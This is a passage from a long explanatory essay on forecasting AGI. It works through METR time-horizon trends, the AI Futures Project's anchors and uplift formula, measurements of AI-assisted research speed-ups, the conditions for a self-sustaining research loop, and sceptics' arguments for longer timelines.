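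If all the horizons are wrong by the same factor of 2.3, the forecast date moves by only 1.2 doublings, or a little over four months at the present pace. An error in the doubling time would matter more, and ErnestScribbler couldn't rule out that METR had caused one by giving the harder tasks to more skilled people.

Some doublings of task length may also be harder than others. Nguyen and Fithian (2026) estimated the difficulty of 228 METR tasks from the results of 26 AI systems in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*. Among tasks that take humans between 2 and 30 minutes, difficulty hardly rose with length. Going from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier for AI than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. Outside that range, the relationship was close to a straight line, so the finding casts more doubt on part of the historical trend than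 on the recent one.

### From a task length to a date

METR's trend gives a date for an Automated Coder, or for AGI, only once someone decides how long a horizon is enough, and there is no agreed answer. In April 2026 the AI Futures Project reported that Kokotajlo had cut the 80% horizon required for Automated Coder from three years to one because he found Claude Opus 4.6 so impressive. Lifland had set it at about 125 years in the original version of the group's model.

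The sums below show what is at stake. They take one working week (40 hours) as the 50% horizon in November 2026, assume that the 80% horizon is a fifth of that, and extend it at a steady rate:

| 80% horizon required | Doublings needed | Date if it doubles every 3.6 months | Date if it doubles every 7 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 month | 4.4 | March 2028 | June 2029 |
| 1 year | 8.0 | April 2029 | July 2031 |
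| 3 years | 9.6 | September 2029 | June 2032 |
| 125 years | 14.9 | May 2031 | August 2035 |

The choice of threshold therefore moves the date by about three years at the present pace and about six at the older pace. The choice of success rate matters less. *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (2025) calculates that AI can do a task with 80% reliability about two doublings after it can do it with 50% reliability. Two doublings used to take 14 months and now take about seven.

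A requirement of 125 years is worth considering, even though no programmer works that long, because METR's tasks are cleaner than real work. A computer can score them, and the people METR timed started with no knowledge of the project. When Kwa and colleagues tried tasks from METR's own code, outside contractors took 5 to 18 times longer than the staff who maintained it, and the AI's success rate was consistent with the contractors' times. An AI company's engineers are more like the maintainers, so an AI would need a longer measured horizon to replace them. This difference alone adds two to four doublings to the required horizon.

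There are also reasons to think a much shorter horizon would be enough. Most projects take less than a year or can be split into parts that do, and many employees at AI companies leave within a year. In a discussion of the model, a reader suggested to the AI Futures Project that an AI could build its own tools for splitting up a large job and checking the parts, which would let it achieve more than METR measures with its simple set-up. Lifland agreed that this could justify a somewhat lower requirement.

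METR's November results are a reason for caution about the cleaner tasks. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) present the new evidence in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, whose full title adds that these capabilities are getting harder to measure. The additions included tasks that depend on judgment. When AI systems designed new tests for METR to use, METR's staff found none of them useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). A company would still want its engineers if its AI could complete month-long coding tasks but couldn't tell which tasks were worth doing.

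The table also assumes steady doublings, and the AI Futures Project thinks growth should eventually be faster than exponential. Its argument is that one day an AI will beat people at tasks of every length. Its horizon will then have no upper limit, and an exponential trend never reaches infinity. Suppose instead that the first doubling takes four months and each later one takes 10% less time than the one before. Then *n* doublings take

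40 × (1 − 0.9^*n*) months,

so ten doublings take 26 months, thirty take 38, and infinitely many take 40.

A reader with a physics background objected that no finite machine can have an infinite horizon, and that superhuman performance doesn't require one. Someone who spends a quarter of a 40-year career writing software does ten years of it, so an AI that reliably completes ten-year tasks is already superhuman. Chess programs passed the best human players long ago and have kept improving at an ordinary pace. Kokotajlo accepted exponential growth with a lower threshold as a reasonable alternative, but still thinks that an AI that gains more than a person from each extra hour of work would eventually outperform people on tasks of any length. The disagreement is partly about what an extremely long horizon would mean, since nobody can time a person on a task that takes 200 years.

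The assumed growth pattern still makes a large difference to the date. In the *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025), which set out the group's December 2025 forecasts, switching Kokotajlo's settings from faster-than-exponential to exponential growth moved the forecast date for Automated Coder from 2029 to 2034.

### The AI 2027 model and its critic

The *AI 2027* scenario's model relied heavily on this kind of growth. It extended METR's trend to the horizon needed for a "superhuman coder", a milestone a bit harder than Automated Coder, and then allowed for AI speeding up its own development. With every input at its median, it gave a date of January 2027 if doublings got faster and September 2028 if they didn't.

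In June 2025, titotal (2025), in *A deep critique of AI 2027's bad timeline models*, objected mainly to the faster-than-exponential curve, which titotal considered badly justified, both in theory and by the data. Such a curve also makes a model insensitive to its starting point. In the example above, an AI that starts with a horizon a million times shorter needs 20 more doublings, thirty instead of ten. These would add 80 months if every doubling took four months, but they add only 12 when each doubling takes less time than the last. The date therefore depends mostly on the assumed shape of the curve, and little on the evidence about present-day AI.

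Lifland checked the critique for errors before publication and released an updated model. titotal credited it with fixing some of the problems but said that most of the objections still stood. Lifland conceded that the model was imperfect but still thought it the least bad one available, partly because nobody had produced a better one. Publishing it also let people see where the dates in *AI 2027* came from, which made titotal's critique possible. These are fair reasons for publishing the model, but they do little to support its dates, because it could be the best model available and still be too weak to rely on.

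The group later found further problems itself. In December 2025 it replaced the old model with the AI Futures Model, which, with Lifland's median inputs, put the superhuman coder in December 2031, nearly five years later than the old model's January 2027. According to the *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model*, about two of those years came from a lower estimate of how much AI speeds up progress before coding is fully automated. The old model had ignored that research gets harder as the easy discoveries run out. It had also overestimated the speed-up from AI systems more advanced than those of the day but short of the superhuman coder, partly because of a bug. Revised inputs for the horizon trend, slower projected growth in computing power and staff, and the computing power that experiments need each added about a year.

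So most of the change came from correcting the model, and only a little from new evidence about AI. The new model still used faster-than-exponential growth in its median case, so titotal's central objection applied to it too, though users can turn that assumption off.

### The AI Futures Model

Like Cotra's model, the new model projects effective compute, and like Davidson's, it lets AI speed up the research. It estimates how much effective compute an Automated Coder needs by extending a trend in what AI can do. The forecasters enter a range for each uncertain input, and the model runs many simulations with values drawn from those ranges, producing a spread of dates.

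The first stage ends with Automated Coder. After that, the most important input is research taste, the skill of choosing directions, picking experiments and learning from them. Fully automated coding makes experiments quicker to set up, but a company still has a limited number of chips to run them on, and better taste makes each experiment more useful. Once AI has the taste of the best human researcher, it can replace the whole research staff. The pace after that depends on whether AI's taste improves faster than new ideas get harder to find. In December 2025, with Lifland's inputs, better taste alone made each doubling of research speed quicker than the last in 38% of simulations. In the median case, each doubling took 20% longer than the one before.

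At first the model used only METR's time horizon to place Automated Coder. In August 2026, Lifland and colleagues explained that this had "huge weaknesses", namely the two gaps described above, and added two other ways of doing it. The three methods, or anchors, are now:

- **Time horizon.** Extend METR's trend to the horizon that an Automated Coder would need.
- **Coding uplift.** Estimate how much AI speeds up engineers at AI companies, and extend this to the speed-up that an Automated Coder would provide.
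- **Revenue.** Extend the leading AI company's annual revenue to the level it might have when an Automated Coder arrives.

Revenue is the most reliably measured of the inputs, but it is the least closely tied to the milestone. So far it has risen tenfold for every 15 points on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many AI tests into one score and rises by about 15 points a year. But revenue also depends on prices and on how many chips a company uses to serve customers, and nobody knows how much an AI company would be earning when its engineers become unnecessary. In 2025 the group described a cruder version that simply extends revenue growth. Leading AI companies were earning around $20 billion a year, and if that kept growing 4.1-fold annually, it would reach $100 trillion, most of the world economy, at the end of 2031. No company has ever grown that fast for long, and the group expects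 growth to slow.

Lifland and colleagues give uplift the most weight. Time horizons are easier to measure, but the horizon that corresponds to an Automated Coder is much more uncertain than the uplift.

### Working the uplift sum

The full model is complicated, but Lifland and colleagues also describe a version with three inputs that gives similar results. An uplift of 1x means that AI is no help at all, so they assume that the part above 1 grows exponentially:

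months = doubling time × log₂((target uplift − 1) ÷ (present uplift − 1)).

In August 2026 Kokotajlo's median inputs were a present uplift of 2x, a target of 20x and a doubling time of five months. The part above 1 has to grow from 1 to 19, which takes log₂ 19, or about 4.25, doublings. That comes to 21 months, or roughly May 2028. Other inputs give other dates:

| Present uplift | Target uplift | Doubling time | Months from August 2026 | Date |
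|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2x | 20x | 5 months | 21 | May 2028 |
| 2x | 20x | 3.5 months | 15 | November 2027 |
| 1.2x | 20x | 5 months | 33 | May 2029 |
| 2x | 32x | 5 months | 25 | September 2028 |
| 4x | 20x | 5 months | 13 | September 2027 |

The target matters least of the three. The full model's median target is 32x, and using that instead of 20x makes the forecast date less than four months later. This low sensitivity to the target is the main advantage over time horizons, where reasonable people choose thresholds that differ by a factor of more than 100.

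The forecast date is very sensitive to present uplift when that uplift is small. Lowering it from 4x to 2x delays the date by eight months, and lowering it from 2x to 1.2x adds another twelve. Kokotajlo treats 1.04x as roughly the lowest possible value, which would put the date in spring 2030. Measured and reported uplifts cover almost this whole range, from METR's experiment (1.04x to 1.2x, which METR believes is too low) to an April 2026 survey of Anthropic's staff (4x).

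The 3.5-month doubling time comes from the Anthropic surveys. Staff reported an uplift of 1.25x at first and 4x seven months later. The uplift above 1x therefore grew twelvefold, from 0.25 to 3, doubling about every two months. Kokotajlo raised the doubling time to 3.5 months because the last survey followed an unusually strong new system, Claude Mythos Preview. He then raised it to five months, deferring to colleagues who thought growth was slower.

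Employees probably overestimate how much AI helps them, but this wouldn't affect the doubling time if they always exaggerate by the same factor. If the true gain is always a third of the reported gain, both grow twelvefold together. The doubling time would be wrong if the exaggeration grew between the two surveys. That could well have happened, since enthusiasm for coding agents was much higher by the second survey, but two surveys can't show whether it did.

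In August, Kokotajlo's published median for Automated Coder was November 2027, six months earlier than the formula gives. In the full model, the doubling time shortens as AI approaches the milestone, because AI speeds up its own development and the tasks that only people can do eventually run out. Kokotajlo also moved the full model's result a month earlier to account for how closely events had followed *AI 2027*.

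### Are three anchors better than one?

With Kokotajlo's inputs, all three anchors gave nearly the same date for Automated Coder. Kokotajlo was "struck" by this and became slightly more confident as a result. The agreement is weaker evidence than it would be if three groups had worked separately, because Kokotajlo chose the inputs for all three.

Lifland and colleagues tried not to look at the results while choosing inputs, and Kokotajlo reports guessing the values before seeing what they implied. They admit that they may have unconsciously leaned towards the views they already held, and that Lifland looked at the results of the simple uplift formula before settling on inputs for that anchor. Even without looking at the results, a forecaster can know roughly what they'll be. Someone who already expects full coding automation in about two years will tend to find a one-year horizon more plausible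 than a 125-year one. The time-horizon requirement fell from three years to one because a new AI had made a strong impression, and the same impression could easily affect a guess about uplift.

A reader commenting on Astral Codex Ten had a similar suspicion about Cotra's report. The reader suspected that social pressure had more or less fixed the date in advance, so a better estimate of algorithmic progress would only have led to changes in other inputs. The reply was that only one suitable study of algorithmic progress existed at the time, which left little room to adjust that input. There is more room to adjust the AI Futures Project's anchors, because the horizon and revenue thresholds don't come from any study.

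Even with honest inputs, the three anchors would share many errors, because they all rely on the same projections of computing power, staff and research progress. They also all reflect the rapid improvement of coding agents since 2024, which has lengthened METR's horizons, raised the uplift that engineers report and brought in much of the new revenue. If AI keeps getting better at work a computer can check while its judgment lags, all three anchors will give dates that are too early.

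Averaging the three anchors' dates helps less if their errors are shared. Suppose each date is typically wrong by two years. The average is typically wrong by about 1.2 years if the errors are independent, but by 1.9 years if they have a correlation of 0.8, in which case the second and third anchors add almost no accuracy. Nobody knows the true correlation, but it's probably closer to 0.8 than to zero. The agreement does show that Kokotajlo's beliefs about horizons, uplift and revenue fit together, but it's only weak evidence that they're right.

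The evidence would be better if outsiders chose the thresholds without knowing the resulting dates. Sarma and colleagues recommend more broadly that independent institutions test the assumptions of influential models and compare their predictions with what happens. They list the lack of such validation among the field's main weaknesses.

In early November METR estimated that Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as its historical rate, and that perhaps 80% of the acceleration was due to AI. Lifland and colleagues calculate that this amounts to a 1.7x speed-up from AI alone, which is five months ahead of the *AI 2027* scenario and much more than any of them had expected. It is the main reason they now expect the Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027. In August even Kokotajlo, the most bullish of them, gave it only an even chance of arriving before 2029. METR's estimate measures Davidson's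 feedback loop directly, and the forecasters didn't choose the number themselves. But it is rough, and METR would not be surprised if the overall acceleration were anywhere from 1.3x to 3x.

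## Why do some researchers expect it within a few years?

The argument for a near date has four premises:

1. Computing power, algorithms and training data will keep improving for at least some years.
2. AI will keep getting more capable as they do.
3. AI will soon do most of the work of AI research.
4. Research will then go much faster.

Growing inputs alone might produce AGI if the remaining gap is small. Forecasts of 2027 or 2028 usually also rely on AI automating its own research, and most of the new evidence from 2026 is about this automation.

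### Counting orders of magnitude

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, gave the best-known version of the argument in *Situational Awareness* (2024). He estimated that the computing power used for training was growing about 3.2x a year and that the efficiency of algorithms was growing at the same rate, so effective compute, the product of the two, was growing about tenfold a year. He also counted gains from what he called "unhobbling", which meant letting a model reason before it answers, use a computer and work on a task for longer.

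Aschenbrenner wrote that AI had gone from the level of a preschooler to that of a smart high-school student in the four years from GPT-2 to GPT-4. He argued that a second jump of that size by 2027 would produce a system that could do an AI researcher's job. Companies could then run enormous numbers of copies, which might make a decade of algorithmic progress in a year.

His growth rates have held up well. Epoch AI's later data put the growth of effective compute at 10.7x a year, and OpenAI released its first reasoning model three months after the essay. The comparison with schoolchildren was the weaker part, because it assumes that AI gains abilities in the same order as people. AI now solves famous open problems in mathematics but is still mediocre at judging which research is worth doing.

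Todd reached a similar conclusion in *The Case for AGI by 2030* (2025), written for the careers charity 80,000 Hours. He expected bigger models, training in reasoning, longer thinking and better agent software to keep delivering progress until about 2028, when AI might complete several-week projects unaided. After that, money, chips and electricity would become hard to find. Either AI would be good enough by around 2030 to speed up research and the economy, or progress would slow markedly. On this view, most of the chance of AGI falls within the next few years, and if it hasn't arrived by the early 2030s, it could take much longer. With more than a year to go until 2028, the best systems already finish tasks that take a person about a working week.

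### Will the inputs keep growing?

Computing power is the easiest input to project, because companies order chips and build data centres well in advance. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) cites estimates that the computation used in training has grown 4–5x a year since 2010 and that the supply of AI chips grows about 3.3x a year.

The computation used in training runs can keep growing 4x a year for some years, but not for decades, because the runs would become too expensive. As a rough calculation, suppose a run costs $1 billion today and a dollar buys 1.4x more computation each year. The cost of a run would then rise 2.9x a year and reach about $190 billion after five years, which a few companies might conceivably pay. After ten years it would be $36 trillion, more than the United States produces in a year.

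Algorithms have improved just as reliably. According to Cunningham and colleagues, the time needed to train a model that predicts text as well as GPT-2 fell 700-fold between 2019 and 2026, or about 2.5x a year. Estimates that cover all stages of training range from 3.5x to 10x a year.

In November 2026, OpenAI published its record of pretraining loss, which measures how badly a model predicts unseen text before any further training. METR's *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (2026) calculated from this record that loss has fallen about seven times faster since early 2026 than it did from 2022 through 2025. Standard scaling laws suggest a slowdown instead, since each further tenfold increase in computation should reduce the loss by less than the one before. But the loss was measured on OpenAI's own code, so the trend may not hold for other kinds of text. More computing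 power, better data or better algorithms could each make loss fall faster, and a loss curve doesn't show which of them is responsible.

Data is the most disputed input. Some economists expect a shortage of good text to hold AI back. However, a study that Cunningham and colleagues cite argues that most algorithmic progress lets models learn more from the same amount of text. Companies also train AI by having it attempt problems and rewarding correct answers, which requires no new human text. This works best where a computer can check the answer.

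### Does capability follow?

Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) found that progress has sped up since 2023 on three of four measures (the Epoch Capabilities Index, METR's time horizon and a set of mathematics tests). It fitted eight kinds of curve to past results and compared how well each predicted later ones. Reasoning models brought a one-off jump in capabilities and then improved two to three times faster than other models.

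Progress on the fourth measure, WeirdML, did not speed up. WeirdML gives an AI only five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools, and Epoch AI suspects that companies haven't trained for such conditions. Epoch AI also warns that the three measures on which progress did speed up are mostly about programming and mathematics, where answers are easy to check. That is a serious limitation for a forecast of TED-AI, which has to match experts at nearly everything. It matters less for a forecast of automated AI research, because so much of that research is programming and mathematics.

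### How much AI research can AI already do?

OpenAI publishes some of the most detailed figures. In *Research acceleration: The view inside OpenAI* (September 2026), the company announced that it had reached its goal of an "automated research intern", a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. Its next goal is an automated AI researcher by March 2028. By mid-August, OpenAI's agents were working 3.1 eight-hour days for every working day of its human researchers, up from less than one before June.

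OpenAI's *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (November 2026) estimates how often agents finish a research task without human help, because hours of work don't show whether the work was any good. For tasks that would take a person two to four hours, the estimated rate rose from 23% in March to 46% in October. For tasks of four to eight hours, it rose from 13% to 35%, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026). The kind of work made a bigger difference than its length. Agents succeeded 79% of the time at monitoring training runs, but only 25% of the time at writing the code that runs finished models for users.

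The 46% covers only tasks that researchers chose to hand over, so it doesn't measure the share of AI research that AI does. The agents have improved more than the figures suggest if researchers have started delegating harder tasks, and less if researchers have learned which tasks not to delegate. Success is also difficult to judge. For the September figures, OpenAI used an AI classifier and left out tasks with uncertain outcomes. In August, high-level planning still made up a minimal fraction of what the agents wrote.

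Planning matters because a company that automates everything else still has to decide which experiments to run. *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) tests this skill separately from coding. One AI proposes experiments and interprets the results, while a second AI, the same one in every run, writes the code. The eight tasks cover subjects such as choosing training data or training a small language model, and each run gets 40 hours of computation on one chip. Jaffe and Sherburn also recruited 24 experts, many of them recently at leading AI companies, who attempted tasks under the same rules. The best human attempt at each task set the standard.

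An AI's score is the computation the expert needed to reach a result divided by the computation the AI needed to reach the same result. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 scored 2.3x, as if it had reached in about 17 hours what took the expert 40, and its runs cost about a thirtieth as much. The uncertainty is large because there were only eight tasks (the 95% confidence interval is 1.15x to 4.37x). The trend is clearer, with the best score doubling every three months since December 2025, compared with every 14 months before that.

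Jaffe and Sherburn also measured the quality of the final result, regardless of how quickly the AI reached it. That quality has doubled every 14.6 months since 2023, with no significant acceleration. AI has become much faster at reaching a good result, but its best results are improving at the old pace, which a forecast based only on the three-month doubling would not account for.

Most of the AI's submissions tuned or combined known methods. Jaffe and Sherburn had an AI classify 540 of them, and it found none with a component new to the literature. None of the human experts' submissions had one either, so the tasks may leave little room for invention.

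TasteVal also gives the AI a problem and, in the main test, a clear score to aim for. When Jaffe and Sherburn withheld the scoring method on four tasks, the two models they tested needed about twice as much computation, although with so few tasks this could be chance. AI looks weaker when it has to decide for itself what matters:

- Baig, Joren and Benton (2026), in *TASTE*, asked models to choose the better of two AI safety proposals. The best model agreed with experienced researchers 60% of the time, compared with an estimated 77% for other researchers and 50% for a coin.
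- Hall and Myers (2026), in *Can AI Out-Research My PhD Advisor?*, compared AI with the published work of a leading political scientist. The newest models designed better studies but mostly failed to pick better questions.
- Reilly, Damon and McKinnon (2026), in *LabBench*, gave agents the records of real biology projects and asked for the next step. The best met about 41% of the criteria. One-sentence hints showed that the agents already had the knowledge they needed.

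METR reached a similar conclusion after a visit to Anthropic between August and October 2026 that combined internal data with staff interviews. According to Globaia's summary of the findings, AI sped up Anthropic's research mainly by helping people. It could not yet make highly significant contributions on its own to the most important parts of training a model, though researchers saw "signs of life". AI could soon do most of the hours of work in AI research, and arguably already does at OpenAI, but it is much less certain that AI will soon make most of the decisions.

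### How much faster do developers work with AI?

Measurements of this range from a slowdown to an eightfold gain:

| Measurement | Period | Speed with AI compared with no AI |
|---|---|---|
| METR's controlled experiment | Early 2025 | 0.84x |
| METR's follow-up experiment | From August 2025 | 1.04x to 1.2x |
| METR's survey of technical workers | 2026 | 1.4x to 2x |
| Anthropic's staff survey | April 2026 | about 4x |
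| Code merged per Anthropic engineer | 2024 to mid-2026 | about 8x (growth over the period) |

In the first experiment, *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025), 16 developers listed 246 real tasks from software projects they knew well. The researchers randomly chose whether to allow AI on each task. Developers took 19% longer when they could use it. Beforehand they expected AI to save 24% of their time, and afterwards they still believed it had saved 20%.

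METR began a follow-up study in August 2025 with more developers and newer tools. It reported in *We are changing our developer productivity experiment design* (2026) that developers from the original study now took about 18% less time with AI and new recruits about 4% less, but both confidence intervals included zero. METR thinks the true gain is larger because some developers refused to take part if it meant working without AI on half their tasks, and 30% to 50% of participants said they had held back tasks they didn't want to do without it.

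An invented example shows how much this can matter. A developer has ten tasks of equal length, and AI makes five of them three times faster but doesn't speed up the other five. With AI, all ten take as long as 6.7 tasks would without it, a 1.5x speedup. If the developer holds back four of the tasks where AI helps most, the remaining six take as long as 5.3 would without AI, and the measured speedup is only 1.13x.

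Anthropic's figure has the opposite problem. Its staff estimated their own gain, and the 2025 experiment showed that developers can be wrong about whether AI saves them time at all. "Productivity" is also vague. An engineer who runs five agents at once and reports getting four times as much done may be counting tools and charts that nobody would have bothered to make before. Cunningham and colleagues cite Anthropic's data on the amount of code written, but this is a poor measure of progress because agents tend to write a lot of code.

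The dates also explain part of the difference, since Anthropic's survey took place about a year after the first experiment and followed Claude Mythos Preview. Timing single tasks also misses the gain from working on several at once, which was rare in early 2025. So the true figure for spring 2026 was probably above METR's 1.2x and below Anthropic's 4x. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive, I would radically shorten my timelines* argues that getting better measurements looks hard but doable.

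### Experiments, chips and waiting

The main objection to expecting a large speed-up is that coding is only part of research. A hypothetical ten-week project might involve four weeks of coding, four of waiting for experiments and two of deciding what to do. If AI made the coding ten times faster, the project would still take 6.4 weeks, a speed-up of about 1.6x. Even if the coding took no time, the speed-up would be only about 1.7x.

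Experiments need chips, and companies already use most of theirs for experiments. By one estimate that Cunningham and colleagues cite, OpenAI used 90% of its research computation in 2024 on experiments and 10% on final training runs. The agents need chips too, so they compete with experiments for them. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of research computation going to its coding agents had grown 100-fold in six months. Udinmwen (2026) reports in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* that the heaviest users run up bills of $23,000 a day.

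Some research steps also have to happen one after another. A thousand AI researchers can start a thousand experiments at once, but they can't learn from a result before it comes in. The economist Phil Trammell argues in a paper that these "parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity" even after AI has automated research.

One reply is that better judgment makes up for scarce chips. If AI needs 2.3 times less computation per result, as in TasteVal, the experiments in the example take 1.7 weeks instead of four. The whole project then takes 4.1 weeks, a 2.4x speedup with the same hardware. TasteVal's tasks allow only one experiment at a time on one chip, so its result also counts against the objection about waiting.

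Another reply, with weaker evidence, is that AI could think more and experiment less. Making Claude Opus 5.0 think much longer between experiments raised its efficiency 1.38-fold and cost 53% more, but the confidence interval included the possibility of no gain. Jaffe and Sherburn also asked models to predict the results of experiments. On the present trend, models will not close 90% of the gap between a naive guess and the best possible prediction until October 2030, and until then they will have to run most of the experiments.

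The size of the bottleneck is a question of how much faster people would have to work for overall progress to double. According to Redwood Research, Anthropic has estimated that it would take about ten times the gain it observed, or roughly 40x. Redwood Research's guess is 5x, and it puts the AI Futures Model's figure at about 8x. If overall progress rises as a fixed power of working speed, a 4x gain for staff would speed up progress as follows:

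| Speed-up of work needed to double progress | Overall progress when staff work 4x faster |
|---|---|
| 40x (Anthropic) | 1.3x |
| 8x (AI Futures Model) | 1.6x |
| 5x (Redwood Research) | 1.8x |

The 1.7x speed-up that Lifland and colleagues derived from METR's findings at Anthropic fits the lower requirements better. Those findings concern well-specified tasks, and METR ruled out faster growth in training computation as a cause. Under Anthropic's 40x requirement, a 1.7x speed-up would require staff to work about 17 times faster, which nobody has reported. But at the bottom of METR's range, progress is only 1.3x faster, so Anthropic's pessimism about bottlenecks could still be right.

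### When would the loop accelerate, and when would it fizzle?

A speed-up can help AI research without growing by itself. For it to do so, each improvement in AI has to produce a further improvement at least as large. Cunningham and colleagues express this as a product of three quantities:

strength of the loop = *r* × *p* × *c*.

Here *r* is the return to research, the percentage by which algorithms eventually improve when research effort rises by 1%. *p* is how much each point on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) raises research productivity, and *c* is how many ECI points better algorithms add. Cunningham and colleagues put *c* at about 6.5, so a tenfold improvement in algorithms adds 15 points. They set *r* to 1 because algorithms and research inputs have both roughly tripled each year. The strength then reaches 1 when *p* is about 15%. They roughly estimate that *p* has been 9% since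 coding agents appeared, which gives a strength of about 0.6.

With a strength of 0.6, a 10% improvement in algorithms leads to a further gain of 6%, then 3.6%, and so on, until the gains fizzle out at a total of around 25%. With a strength of 1.2, the same 10% leads to 12%, then about 14%, and the gains keep growing even if the company adds no chips or researchers.

Progress can still be fast if the loop fizzles out in this sense. Companies keep buying chips and hiring researchers, and a loop with a strength of 0.6 would eventually make the resulting algorithmic progress about two and a half times as fast as it would be with no loop. AGI could arrive soon without a self-sustaining loop, though superintelligence a year later would probably require one.

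The 15% threshold is less solid than it looks. Two of the estimates that Cunningham and colleagues list for algorithmic progress would move it a long way, and so would faster growth in research inputs:

| Algorithms improve each year by | Research inputs grow each year by | Gain needed per ECI point |
|---|---|---|
| 3x | 3x | 15% |
| 10x | 3x | 7% |
| 2.5x | 3x | 18% |
| 3x | 5x | 23% |

If 10x is right, the estimated gain of 9% is already enough for the loop to sustain itself. If inputs now grow 5x a year, which is possible given how much more computation agents use, 9% falls far short. The estimate also relies on engineers' reports of how much AI helps them, so it is too high if they exaggerate. Cunningham and colleagues conclude that the loop is probably not self-sustaining yet, but is getting stronger and could soon become so.

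Their estimate leaves out research taste. Jaffe and Sherburn add it, using their finding that the efficiency of experiments doubles every 4.6 ECI points. The remaining input is how much more work an AI researcher does when it becomes more capable. In a laboratory where AI directs every experiment and no research money goes to people, the loop would sustain itself over most of the plausible range for this input. If people still receive a third of the spending, the loop sustains itself only in the upper half of that range, and not at all once experiments take more than about 30% of the budget. The last decisions left to people therefore matter a great deal, and they are the part of research where AI currently does worst. Jaffe and Sherburn call the exercise a naive extrapolation because it assumes that what holds for experiments on one chip with a clear score also holds for a company's largest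 experiments.

Progress can stop accelerating even after AI begins to improve how AI is trained. Cunningham and colleagues expect "growth spurts", because AI will improve some parts of training much more than others. A program that already uses half of a chip's capacity can at most become twice as fast, however capable the AI that rewrites it. After that, progress depends on the parts AI has not improved, such as the basic design of the model, where testing an idea is slow and expensive.

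Even if AI keeps speeding up its own improvement, it might become very good at AI research and not much better at other things. That loop requires only the skills used in AI research, and a computer can check most of them. If the rest of the economy needs skills that a computer can't check, or data that nobody has collected, AI research could accelerate for years before economic growth did.

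## Why do others expect decades, or slow change?

People who doubt that AI will transform society within a few years make two arguments. The first is that present methods lack some ability that general intelligence requires, so AGI has to wait for new ideas. The second is that even very capable AI will take decades to reshape the economy, because companies, professions and governments change slowly.

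Someone can expect transformative AI to take decades to arrive without expecting its effects to be slow, and vice versa. In 2025 Ege Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu, founders of the AI start-up Mechanize, thought AI would need about two more decades before it could replace office workers, but that the economy would then grow explosively. The Princeton computer scientists Narayanan and Kapoor (2025), in *AI as Normal Technology*, expect the effects of AI to take decades, and they don't think faster progress in the laboratory would speed them up much.

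### Abilities that may be missing

In early 2025 Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, told the news agency AFP that nobody would reach human-level AI "by just scaling up LLMs", the large language models behind systems such as ChatGPT (Fortune, 2025). LeCun thinks predicting text doesn't give an AI a dependable model of the world that it could use to work out what its actions will do. Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist, has argued for decades that neural networks do well on cases like those in their training data and fail unpredictably on unfamiliar ones.

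In 2025, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel put more weight on learning on the job. A good employee is worth much more after six months than in the first week because they have learned what the clients dislike and which shortcuts cause trouble. A language model starts each task with what it learned in training and any notes someone gives it.

Robotics researchers make a fuller version of the point about world models in a chapter of a report by the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, AAAI (2025). Text leaves out the everyday knowledge that writers assume their readers share. Video shows which events occur together, but an agent usually has to act and see what happens to learn which one causes the other. The researchers acknowledge that a body isn't strictly necessary for learning about causes, and they see no intrinsic obstacle to building robots with human-level abilities.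 Their argument is therefore a reason to expect a delay, but they don't say how long it would be.

Erdil and Besiroglu had other reasons for expecting a long wait. AI mastered hard things like chess and mathematics well before the things people find so easy that they hardly count them as skills, and most jobs are full of these easy things. Major new abilities have also tended to come with large increases in computing power, which can't keep growing at the present rate for much longer. And they doubted that AI could speed up its own research much, because the need to run experiments would limit it.

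### What did the AAAI survey ask?

In the AAAI report's survey, 76% of the researchers who answered thought that "scaling up current AI approaches" to yield AGI was "unlikely" or "very unlikely" to succeed, a figure sceptics often quote. The survey had 475 participants, mostly academics, and accompanied the work of a panel of 24 researchers between summer 2024 and spring 2025. According to The Decoder's *Most AI researchers are skeptical about language models achieving AGI*, the panel found that AI systems struggled with long-term planning, couldn't learn continuously and lacked human-like memory for particular events.

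The 76% probably represents fewer than 361 of the 475 participants, because they chose which of the report's 17 topics to answer questions on. Only 31% answered on robots and embodiment, and 36% on *AI Perception vs. Reality*. Percentages in the chapter on ethics and safety, such as 49.38% and 71.88%, are consistent with 160 respondents. If the AGI questions also drew about a third of the participants, the 76% represents roughly 120 people, all of whom chose the topic.

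A bigger limitation is that the question didn't specify a date. A researcher who thinks AGI needs one new idea, and expects somebody to have that idea next year, would answer "very unlikely", and so would a researcher who doesn't expect AGI before 2100. It's also unclear what counts as a current approach. Since the survey, companies have relied heavily on rewarding models for correct reasoning, a method that was just coming into wide use at the time. If that method led to AGI, some respondents would say they had been wrong, and others would say the method didn't count as scaling.

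### Which of these claims has AI overturned?

At least one specific claim has not survived. In talks from 2023 onwards, LeCun argued that a language model's errors must build up, because it produces its answer one piece at a time. If each piece has a 1% chance of sending the answer off course for good, an answer of 500 pieces comes out right with a probability of

0.99⁵⁰⁰ ≈ 0.007,

or less than 1%. A hard proof or a week of programming takes far more than 500 pieces, and AI now manages both. The arithmetic was fine. The mistake was to assume that errors are final, when models can notice many of their errors and go back.

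AI's results in mathematics also show that language models can do more than recombine what they have read, because a famous open problem has no published solution to copy. Long-term planning, which the AAAI panel listed as a weakness, is no longer a general failing, at least in software.

But a computer can check proofs and programs, so an AI can find out that an attempt failed and try again. Much of ordinary work has no such automatic check, and Marcus's objection about unfamiliar situations has weakened less there. Marcus has also long recommended combining neural networks with the explicit, rule-following methods of older AI. A model that runs its own code or uses a proof checker does roughly that, so AI's successes with proofs and programs partly support his recommendation.

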